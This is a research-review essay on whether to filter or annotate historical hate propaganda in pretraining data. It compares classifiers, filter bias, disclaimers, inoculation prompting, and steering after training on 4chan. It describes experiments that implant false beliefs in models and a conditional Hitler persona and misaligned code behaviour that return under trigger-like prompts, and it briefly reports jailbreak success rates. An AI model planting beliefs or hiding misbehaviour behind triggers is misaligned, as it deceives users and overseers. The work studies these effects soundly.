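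| Llama's label | Celadon: 0 | Celadon: 1 | Celadon: 2 | Celadon: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119,789 | 1,441 | 1,056 | 334 | 122,620 |
| 1 | 982 | 2,225 | 283 | 79 | 3,569 |
| 2 | 948 | 247 | 3,162 | 187 | 4,544 |
| 3 | 544 | 127 | 253 | 1,641 | 2,565 |

Celadon's scores matched Llama's on 95% of the passages, but a program that gave every passage a 0 would have matched them on 92%.

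In the bottom row, Celadon gave a 3 to 1,641 (64%) of the 2,565 passages that Llama had labelled 3, and a 0 to 544 (21%). The researchers write that when Celadon errs, it usually scores a passage one step too low. That is true for violence, where it gave a 0 to only 4% of the worst passages, but not for race, where the worst passages that it didn't score 3 were more likely to get a 0 than a 1 or a 2.

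Celadon gave 2,241 passages the label 3, and Llama had given 73% of them the same label. That share would probably be lower in a real corpus, because the team left out much of the harmless text to give Celadon enough harmful examples. With twice as many passages labelled 0 and the same error rate, the share would fall to 64%.

A developer could flag every passage with a score of 1 or more. That would catch 79% of the passages that Llama labelled 3, but just over a quarter of everything flagged would be text that Llama labelled harmless.

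Part of the trouble may be the way the team trained Celadon. To deal with the shortage of bad examples, they multiplied the penalty for each mistake by a weight that depends on the passage's label:

wᵢ = 4 × log(1 + eᵢ) ÷ [log(1 + e₀) + log(1 + e₁) + log(1 + e₂) + log(1 + e₃)]

Here eᵢ is the number of passages labelled i that Celadon scored differently, plus the number with other labels that it scored i. Harmless passages produce the most errors in total because there are so many of them, even though Celadon handles them best. For the results in the table, the formula gives a weight of 1.07 to passages labelled 0 and 0.92 to those labelled 3. The worst passages therefore count slightly less than the harmless ones, which seems to be the opposite of what the team wanted.

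All these figures measure agreement with Llama, which is often wrong. In one of the paper's examples of a 3 for race, a white Southerner complains that Northerners get nearly all the federal jobs. According to Llama's comment, the passage implies that Northerners are more deserving, which is the opposite of its argument. The comment does also mention a resentful remark about jobs for Black men. If Celadon correctly gave a 0 to a passage like the one about Utah's Gentiles, the test would count that as an error. The true rate of missed propaganda could be higher or lower than the rate in the table, and only people who understand the documents could measure it.

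### The Jesuit oath

The paper's most revealing example, listed under violence, is part of an oath in which a supposed Jesuit promises to obey his superiors like a corpse, to wage secret and open war on Protestants and other heretics, and to kill them without sparing women or infants.

The supposed Jesuit oath is anti-Catholic propaganda. Patheos' *Jesuits in the Closet (And in the Classroom)* discusses it while debunking conspiracy theories, and warns that a claim isn't accurate just because someone wrote it down long ago. It treats the oath as evidence about the people who circulated it, including the worries of Protestants in the 19th-century United States. The oath also fits a much older pattern. *Jesuits conspiracies and conspiracy theories* (McKenzie-McHarg, 2023) describes how opponents of the Jesuits vilified the order over the centuries by accusing it of conspiracies.

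Two machine comments accompany the oath, and both treat it as genuine. The first appears in the supposed newspaper's text, where the oath breaks off. It is a language model's refusal to help, which describes the passage as apparently a 19th-century oath of allegiance to the Jesuit order. The model probably wrote this while correcting the scan, and nobody removed it. The second comment is Llama's explanation for its score of 3, which lists the groups under attack as heretics, Protestants, liberals and women. Neither comment mentions that the oath might be false, or that its real targets were Catholics.

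The score is defensible because the text is extremely violent, but the explanation is much worse. If Llama wrote a content warning along the same lines, a model trained on it could learn the false claim that Jesuits swore to murder Protestants, and a modern note condemning them for it would give that claim more authority. Deleting the oath would have avoided this risk.

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery that incites hatred of Jews by presenting an invented plot as if Jewish leaders had described it themselves. It is so famous that a current model would almost certainly recognise it. An obscure pamphlet with an invented speech by a local rabbi would be a harder test.

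Other samples in the paper can't be from old newspapers, although the paper says they are. One describes white supremacists whose leader was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media. A language model probably wrote this too, but the paper doesn't explain how it got into the data, and it is unclear how many of the two million passages are similar.

### Hateful text and text about hatred

Llama rated a passage about white supremacists 3 for promoting violence, even though it is about the police trying to stop them. This kind of mistake would do the most damage to a historical corpus.

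*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, designed at Microsoft, that uses three labels instead of the usual two, safe and toxic. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally or critically, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. An encyclopaedia article on the history of American riots, for example, is topical.

They had GPT-4o apply the labels to three million English web pages. Pages about hatred and violence turned out to be far more common than pages promoting them:

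| Collection | Promotes hatred or violence | Discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

A filter that flagged both kinds of page would therefore delete roughly six to twelve pages about hatred for every hateful page. The ratio could be quite different in a historical corpus, because newspapers from 1935 differ from modern news sites.

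The labels are least reliable for hatred and violence. Two experienced specialists labelled 491 web pages by hand, 43 of which promoted hatred or violence. GPT-4o found 61% of these, and 73% of the pages it flagged were flagged correctly. The researchers attribute the errors to pages that only report someone's hateful statement. Historians also report such statements when they quote a pamphlet.

The researchers then trained a small model, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels, much as Pleias trained Celadon on Llama's. HarmFormer did well on sexual content, but it found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled as promoting hatred or violence, and 41% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. Again, most of the false alarms were pages that reported on harm. Training a small model on a larger model's labels seems to lose much of the intended distinction between promoting harm and reporting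 on it.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and a current one would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. The remaining obstacle is price. A developer could reduce it by using a small classifier to pick out suspicious passages and a strong model to judge only those, as Pleias intended with Celadon. But the strong model would never receive the 544 passages that Celadon scored 0.

### Whose text the filters remove

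Filters also make more mistakes with writing about some groups of people than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 study of the C4 dataset, showed that a word list can remove harmless writing by and about gay people, as well as sex education. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit from June 2026, checks more systems for the same problem.

The researchers took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl and looked for sentences that mention someone's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters, including C4's word list, and three guardrails for finished models. They then compared how often each system flagged different groups. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are much higher than the rates for ordinary text:

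| Sentences that mention | C4's word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The other three filters produced different results. Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because it has few words aimed at transgender people. It also flagged mentions of Western Europe more often than average. HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit forums, flagged almost nothing.

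A higher rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because C4's list consists largely of sexual vocabulary and many of the sentences about Central America could be pornographic advertisements that most people would be happy to see removed. The researchers asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence from a review that praises a film's drag queen character.

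That is strong evidence that the systems remove too much, but the exact percentages mean less. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are probably harder to judge. The students agreed 85% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because both usually answered "keep". The audit also doesn't report the students' verdicts by group, so it shows that the systems flag sentences about transgender people and Central Americans more often, but not that they make more mistakes about them.

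In this small sample, the students wanted to keep sentences as first-person testimony (16) about as often as they wanted to remove them as hate speech (14). They also wanted to keep a claim that Democrats were using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners who would vote for them. No filter had flagged it, but all three guardrails had. Like the 1923 accusation about the grain, it alleges a hidden motive without using a slur. Even people who dislike such claims disagree about whether a model should train on them.

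The audit doesn't cover religion, so it has no results for text that mentions Jews. A filter for antisemitic propaganda could easily remove too much of that text, since Jewish newspapers of the 1930s wrote about antisemitism constantly.

### What a proper test would need

A set of historical documents labelled by historians would settle most of this question. They would need to know the period and the language, and at least two should label each passage so that others can see where they disagree. Besides a score, they would record whether the passage is propaganda, everyday prejudice or testimony, whom it attacks, and whether the supposed author wrote it. Including both the raw scan and a corrected text would show how much damage scanning does.

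For this test, a team would need only about 350 propaganda passages per language to measure a detection rate of around 64% to within five percentage points. Finding the passages that a classifier misses would be slow. In Celadon's results for race, only about one in 225 passages with a score of 0 had a label of 3, so historians would have to read many ordinary passages, such as shipping news and recipes, to find each one. Searching for the names of persecuted groups would speed this up, but would miss propaganda that uses code words.

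For annotation, the historians would also have to grade the notes. A test of scores alone would count the Jesuit oath as a success.

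## Whether a note changes what a model learns from the text beside it

Even if historians have checked every note in a corpus and found no mistakes, the notes could fail, because the model also trains on the accusations beside them and may learn to repeat those accusations.

### What the training loss rewards

A note c before a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ adds a condition to every term of the pretraining loss, which becomes

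−log p(x₁ | c) − log p(x₂ | c, x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training therefore raises the probability of the accusation whether the note calls it false, calls it true or describes the weather.

Take an invented document of two lines:

> Note: the accusation below is false.
>
> The Jewish dealers have hidden the grain.

After training on many such documents, a model might end up in either of these states (the probabilities are also invented):

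| | Probability of "hidden" with the note | Probability of "hidden" without it | Loss on "hidden" in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Model A has learned the accusation against grain dealers and ignores the note. Model B, which supporters of notes want, has learned that accusations like this one follow notes of this kind. Both models have the same loss on this document because the note is always there in training, so the document gives no reason to prefer B. If the corpus also has articles about grain dealers that carry no note and accuse nobody, those may favor B, because model A will predict them badly.

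A note after the document only adds a term to the training loss, −log p(c | x₁, …, xₙ), for predicting the note itself. Learning to produce the note could help when a user repeats the accusation word for word, but it doesn't directly change how the model answers a user who only asks why bread was expensive in 1923.

### Forty thousand documents with a disclaimer

The closest test of a warning on false claims comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were trying to implant false facts in models, and wanted to know whether a model would still learn them from documents labelled as false.

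The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as an assistant. For each false fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and academic papers, that treated it as true. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the assistant on the mixture. They count a model as believing a claim if it answers questions and carries out tasks as though the claim were true, and maintains the claim when challenged. The 24 false claims ranged from egregious ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, to plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

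The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. In the short version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer one, they also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. In a third, they called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily picked out the disclaimer and identified the documents as false.

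The accusation about the grain is a plausible falsehood. Traders do sometimes hoard, and nothing in basic science or well-known history rules out that some did so in one town in 1923. On this evidence, a warning would fail on plausible falsehoods, which are the claims for which a developer would want one. A model is unlikely to need a warning that gravity doesn't follow an inverse cube law.

A model may still be influenced by a source it recognises as worthless, even when the note is in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option questions along with a prediction from a source that, according to the prompt, was right 25% of the time, so the prediction carried no information. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer, even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 0%, which should have moved them away from it.

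One treatment did stop Llama from treating the false facts as true. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations, each preceded by an instruction that summarized the false story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the story as true. They think the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. The summary can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer had one too. Putting the same instruction before ordinary documents helped less, though more than a disclaimer did. A developer could turn the 1923 article into a conversation by presenting it as the reply to a request for what an antisemitic newspaper of the time would print, but this is untested on real propaganda.

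Another result suggests how a developer could be misled about whether a note works. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues began each document with a short, meaningless marker that they didn't train the model to predict. Combined with the ordinary web pages, the marker made models much less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it hardly changed their answers when someone asked about the claim. A content warning might have the same effect, so that a model stops blaming Jews unprompted but still gives the newspaper's story to a student who asks what happened to the grain.

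The model's belief in a claim also stayed about the same when the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief in some tests, but that edit also changed much else in the documents. This gives some reason to worry more about propaganda that uses statistics than about propaganda that uses strident language.

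Better models probably won't solve the problem by themselves. In tests of several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, although those tests didn't include disclaimers.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports much the same for computer code. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code, either bare or wrapped in warnings not to use it. The model trained on bare code then wrote insecure code 83.3% of the time and the one trained with warnings 76.7%, compared with 16.7% before training. Every answer from the model trained with warnings also included the warning, so it had learned to produce the two together. The study is small. The three rates are consistent with samples of only 30 answers each, so it could have missed a fairly large benefit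 from the warnings. Training on prose that described the flaws without showing any code raised the rate only to 33.3%, which is mildly encouraging for the approach of describing a pamphlet's claims instead of reprinting them.

### Labels that models did learn to use

Earlier work on tone got much better results. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and software put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. When prompted with the marker for acceptable sentences, the trained model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

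That is a thirteenfold drop, though the same classifier placed the markers and graded the results. The method works because every sentence has one marker or the other. The model has to predict both kinds of text, and the marker helps it predict which kind comes next, so model B does have the lower loss. Adding the markers only in later fine-tuning worked less well than using them from the start.

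Gao, Wettig and colleagues later tried something similar in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Prompting a 1.6-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia's address then made its writing markedly less toxic. Meaningless codes in place of the addresses also improved training, so a label mainly has to show which documents share a source and doesn't have to be meaningful.

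A model can also become too dependent on labels. When the researchers kept the addresses on every page until the end of training, the model did worse without them, and its score on a school science test fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. They fixed this by leaving the addresses off for the last 10% of training. A developer who used that fix with propaganda would also have to leave the propaganda out of the final phase, or the model would train on it without its warning.

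A label's detail and position matter too. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages that carried various labels. With a detailed quality score before the text, the model reached the usual performance after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A coarse score with only three levels made no noticeable difference before the text, but it did help after the text, where the model had to predict it. If notes behave like these labels, putting the same warning before every old newspaper would be close to useless. It is far from certain that they do, since the study measured how fast models learned general knowledge and didn't look at harm.

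The later prompt also has to contain enough clues to what the note would have said. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models trained on artificial languages, labels helped when a prompt was long enough to reveal what the label would have said. A prompt containing half a pamphlet gives the model plenty of clues, but a one-line question about grain dealers gives it very few.

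The evidence above doesn't show that a label can change which claims a model accepts, but *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this directly. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of which person each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random string of letters marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. In a second stage, they fine-tuned the model on new statements with the same two strings but no answers. The model learned more of the statements marked with the string that had earlier accompanied the accurate ones.

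The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions and also appeared in models trained from scratch. It grew with model size and shrank as the strings became less reliable. In a more direct test of who was who, models learned statements with a string that was new to them better than statements with the reliable string, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that their model ignored plain English disclaimers. The likely reason is that the random strings predicted whether a statement would fit the other training examples, so learning this lowered the loss. The disclaimers had a meaning, but taking them seriously didn't help the model predict anything else in the training data. If that is right, historians' notes will work best in a corpus that repeatedly confirms them, with police reports, harvest figures and later histories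 that contradict the passages marked as false. Wrong or needless notes would do more harm than a few bad sentences, because they would make the whole set of notes less reliable.

### Notes that give the text away

A note can also reduce what a model learns from a text by making its words easier to predict. Training on a word raises the model's score for that word by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If a note raises the probability of "hidden" from 0.05 to 0.60, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

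Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. In another experiment, training on insecure code made the model generally malicious. Adding an instruction during training that called the model a malicious assistant prevented most of this, and so did one that mentioned the errors in its code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors had no effect. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommends choosing the instruction that, before training, best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

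By that standard, "this document may offend some readers" is a poor note. "This newspaper blames Jewish traders for a shortage and calls for their expulsion" is much better because it makes the next two sentences predictable. A scholarly note about empty grain stores falls in between. The comparison is loose because the experiments used instructions telling an assistant to misbehave, while a warning describes and condemns someone else's writing.

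The suppressed behaviour also tends to come back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, using a case close to historical propaganda. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked for that format after training, a model trained without a note called itself Hitler 31% of the time.

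The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction. With the original instruction they did so nearly every time, so it had strengthened the persona in prompts that included it. Some models also adopted the Hitler persona when told to be funny while role-playing, or even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Training worked better with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, and the persona then returned only with prompts very similar to that instruction.

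In the same study, models learned to write insecure code from examples in which the user said the code was for teaching. They behaved well in standard tests, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. A history teacher would also mention class materials, and so might get the worst behaviour from a model trained on propaganda under a scholarly heading.

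*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two Qwen models, the closer a prompt brought the model's internal state to its state during training, the more strongly the behaviour returned. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did, which would make the dangerous prompts hard to list in advance.

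In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested commentary written into training documents. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehaved in a "quarantine" mode. The documents were split equally among systems that gave risky advice, acted against people on their own account, or helped malicious users. Commentary in the documents attributed the behaviour to the mode. In one example, a researcher's note after dangerous medical advice explained what was wrong with it and how the system would normally answer. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with a marker for the mode in each prompt. Without the marker, the model later gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but hadn't trained on the annotated documents.

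So the commentary shaped what the model learned later, but it didn't fully confine the bad behaviour to prompts with the special marker. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without the marker, raised the rate to 51%. Adding more documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, risky advice was least common with 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that, past some point, the examples of bad behaviour outweigh the statements that confine it. The method didn't work consistently at 30 billion parameters, gave mixed results at 550 billion, and didn't beat ordinary inoculation prompting.

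### False facts, hostile judgements and tone

An extremist pamphlet combines a toxic tone, hostility and false claims, which these experiments treat separately. The tone is the easiest to deal with, since labels from the start of pretraining can keep toxic language separate from the rest. Hostility is harder, because a note can keep a hostile persona out of ordinary conversations but a prompt may bring it back. False claims are the hardest, because a disclaimer does little to stop a model from learning a plausible one.

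Insinuation is even harder to correct. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people had been arrested for arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models did not retain the inflated number but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. The posts' wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number at 24 throughout. A historian's note could likewise correct a pamphlet's figure for how much grain dealers held but leave the idea that the dealers were to blame.

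The same study shows why direct questions are a poor test of a note's effect. After 1,000 false training examples, eight models gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time, but in a game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. For some facts, models answered the direct question correctly but still leaned towards the false answer in the game. A model can therefore repeat the historian's correction but act on the newspaper's story, or repeat the story but act on the correction.

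Most of the discouraging results come from fine-tuning finished models, and false claims could take hold either less or more easily in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues devoted half of their training documents to a single false fact, while one local accusation would be a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. Belief usually appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. One article about one town's grain would probably never reach that number, but the general charge that Jews hoard food, repeated in different words by hundreds of newspapers, easily could. Varying the documents also made the implanted beliefs spread further into related topics.

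On the other hand, a finished assistant already understands what "this is false" means, and that didn't help it. A model at the start of pretraining can't yet understand the note and has to learn from the corpus what notes are for, which the models with toxicity markers and random strings managed to do. The reflections written from a constitution were also in the data from the start, but they were tested for their effect on values, not on historical claims.

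### How human readers compare

People, too, can keep relying on a claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the classic demonstration, volunteers read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked about the smoke. Corrections work better when they supply another cause. For the 1923 article, this is a reason to prefer the scholarly note, which gives a wet summer as the cause, to a warning that only calls the charge antisemitic.

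Warning people about misleading arguments beforehand helps them resist those arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments in which people who had first seen a weakened form of a misleading argument were better at resisting it, and also at resisting related arguments that nobody had mentioned. Psychologists also call this inoculation, but it works differently from the prompts, because a forewarned reader can look for the trick and decide not to be taken in, and pretraining has no such step.

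*When Truth Misleads* (2026) argues that a warning can fail or backfire with people who distrust whoever issues it, which is roughly what Moshe Zimmermann feared from the Munich notes. Models may partly avoid this problem because they start training without that distrust, though they could learn it from the corpus if enough pages dismiss historians as liars.

### An experiment that would settle it

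A useful experiment would involve training models from scratch and varying where the notes appear, what kind they are and how densely they are used. The claims should be invented, so that the models can't learn about them from any other text, and presented in short articles written in the style of old newspapers. Most of the claims should be plausible and some absurd.

One model can test many treatments at once if each claim gets only one. Content warnings, tags, reflections and scholarly notes, each placed before the article, after it or at the claim itself, make 12 combinations. The comparison also needs claims without notes, claims with an irrelevant note of the same length, and claims that never appear in the corpus, which stand for deletion. With 20 claims per treatment and 5,000 articles per claim, the text would come to:

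(12 + 2) × 20 × 5,000 × 500 tokens = 700 million tokens

That is 0.14% of the 500 billion tokens the reflection models trained on. Each treatment should have its own invented group of accused traders, so that researchers can trace hostility towards one group to one kind of note.

Testing the effect of note density, the share of relevant articles that carry a note, requires a separate model for each density, because a model learns what notes mean from the whole corpus. Every article about an annotated claim would carry its note in the first model's training data, half would in the second's, and one in ten would in the third's. Training each model three times would take nine runs. One 3-billion-parameter reflection model took 6,300 processor hours, so nine runs of that size would take about 57,000 hours and cost some $113,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which a large developer could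 easily afford.

After giving every model the same post-training, the researchers would ask each one about the claims directly, set it tasks that depend on them, and have it continue unmarked articles. They would then repeat these tests with prompts that resemble or contradict the notes. If scholarly notes lowered belief in plausible claims much more than irrelevant notes did, and the effect persisted with those prompts, historians' time would be worth paying for. If the notes changed only how often a model brought up the accusations, a developer would do better to spend the money finding the worst false claims and keeping them out of the corpus.

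## Whether reading hateful text makes a model worse or better

Keeping hateful claims out of a corpus is only worthwhile if training on them makes the finished model worse. One hypothesis is that training on thousands of articles like the one from 1923 would make a model readily produce fluent antisemitic text. The rival hypothesis is that it teaches the model to recognise hatred. Developers can then find and suppress the model's internal representation of hatred, which is harder if that representation is weak.

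Both could be true, because exposure might make a base model worse and the assistant built from it better.

### What filtering did in 2023

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a collection of web pages. They removed every page that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, rated above a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. They then measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning on that task, and how well it answered ordinary questions. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

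| Pages removed | Pages left | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

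The third column supports the habit hypothesis and the fourth the recognition hypothesis, but the effect on output is much larger. Removing only the worst 2.3% of pages didn't reduce toxic output at all, so a developer who deletes only a small amount of the worst propaganda might gain very little.

The losses in recognition are less certain. The paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test, so the smallest losses may be noise. The strictest filter clearly lowered the score on a set of hateful posts that people had written to fool classifiers, from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, a set of subtler statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Propaganda without slurs is more like the Toxigen statements, so the result gives little reason to think filtering would stop a model from recognising it.

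Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less training text could also explain the weaker question answering. The strictest filter removed 39% of the pages, and models trained on less text usually answer questions less accurately. The researchers didn't train a model on a random 61% of the pages for comparison.

The researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Removing the books, which include a collection from before 1919, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, recognition of toxic text by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%. This is the study's closest test of old print, though most of the books are modern.

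Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should give priority to recognition, because later training can curb toxic output. They didn't test that second step.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues tested how hateful text affects a model in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan's /pol/ board until these made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the corpus. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes the board as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture. The mixture without 4chan posts still contained a little hateful text, as Mendu and colleagues found in C4.

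Their theory concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For two directions v and w of length 1, the overlap is

|v · w|

An overlap of 0 means that two directions are independent, and 1 means that they lie on the same line. If the directions for hatred and Jewish history had an overlap of 0.6, pushing the model 10 units away from hatred would also move it 6 units along the Jewish history direction, and its answers about that history would probably get worse.

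In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 concepts, Li and colleagues found that concepts with little training data overlapped most with others, and that more data reduced the overlap. They therefore expected toxicity to overlap less with other concepts in a model trained on more toxic text.

The researchers tested this in the larger models with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal numbers whether a text is toxic. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. When 4chan made up 25% of the training data, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none, but more of them were highly accurate. This matters because the researchers then steered the model through the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote, they shifted the numbers in those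 heads away from toxicity, at one of three strengths.

### Worse base models and better steered ones

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where higher is worse.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
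|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The first row supports the habit hypothesis. The others support the recognition hypothesis, because every treatment left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one. Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues warn that other developers would have to find their own best share by experiment.

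Part of the 4chan model's advantage comes from comparing the models at equal steering strengths, because the same strength damages its language more. Medium steering of the 4chan model does about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The greater damage at equal strength also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that a more separate concept should be easier to suppress without side effects.

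The results with ordinary post-training may matter more to developers. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen, where lower is better, and the 10% model scored 27.5, with almost no difference in language loss. On Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 29.7 and 13.0. After training only on example answers, the 10% model was barely better on Toxigen, scoring 37.6 to the clean model's 39.3.

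Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated jailbreaks. Without steering, about 80% succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can leave out the steering, as they can other safeguards, and get the more toxic model in the first row.

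### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model, and the closest results are mixed. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe pages complied with more harmful requests than their untreated one, which favours the recognition hypothesis. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the filtered model did slightly better than the untreated one on a test of values, which weakly favours the habit hypothesis. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) favours the habit hypothesis more strongly. Estimating which training tokens push a model towards toxic output, and suppressing their influence during training, cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

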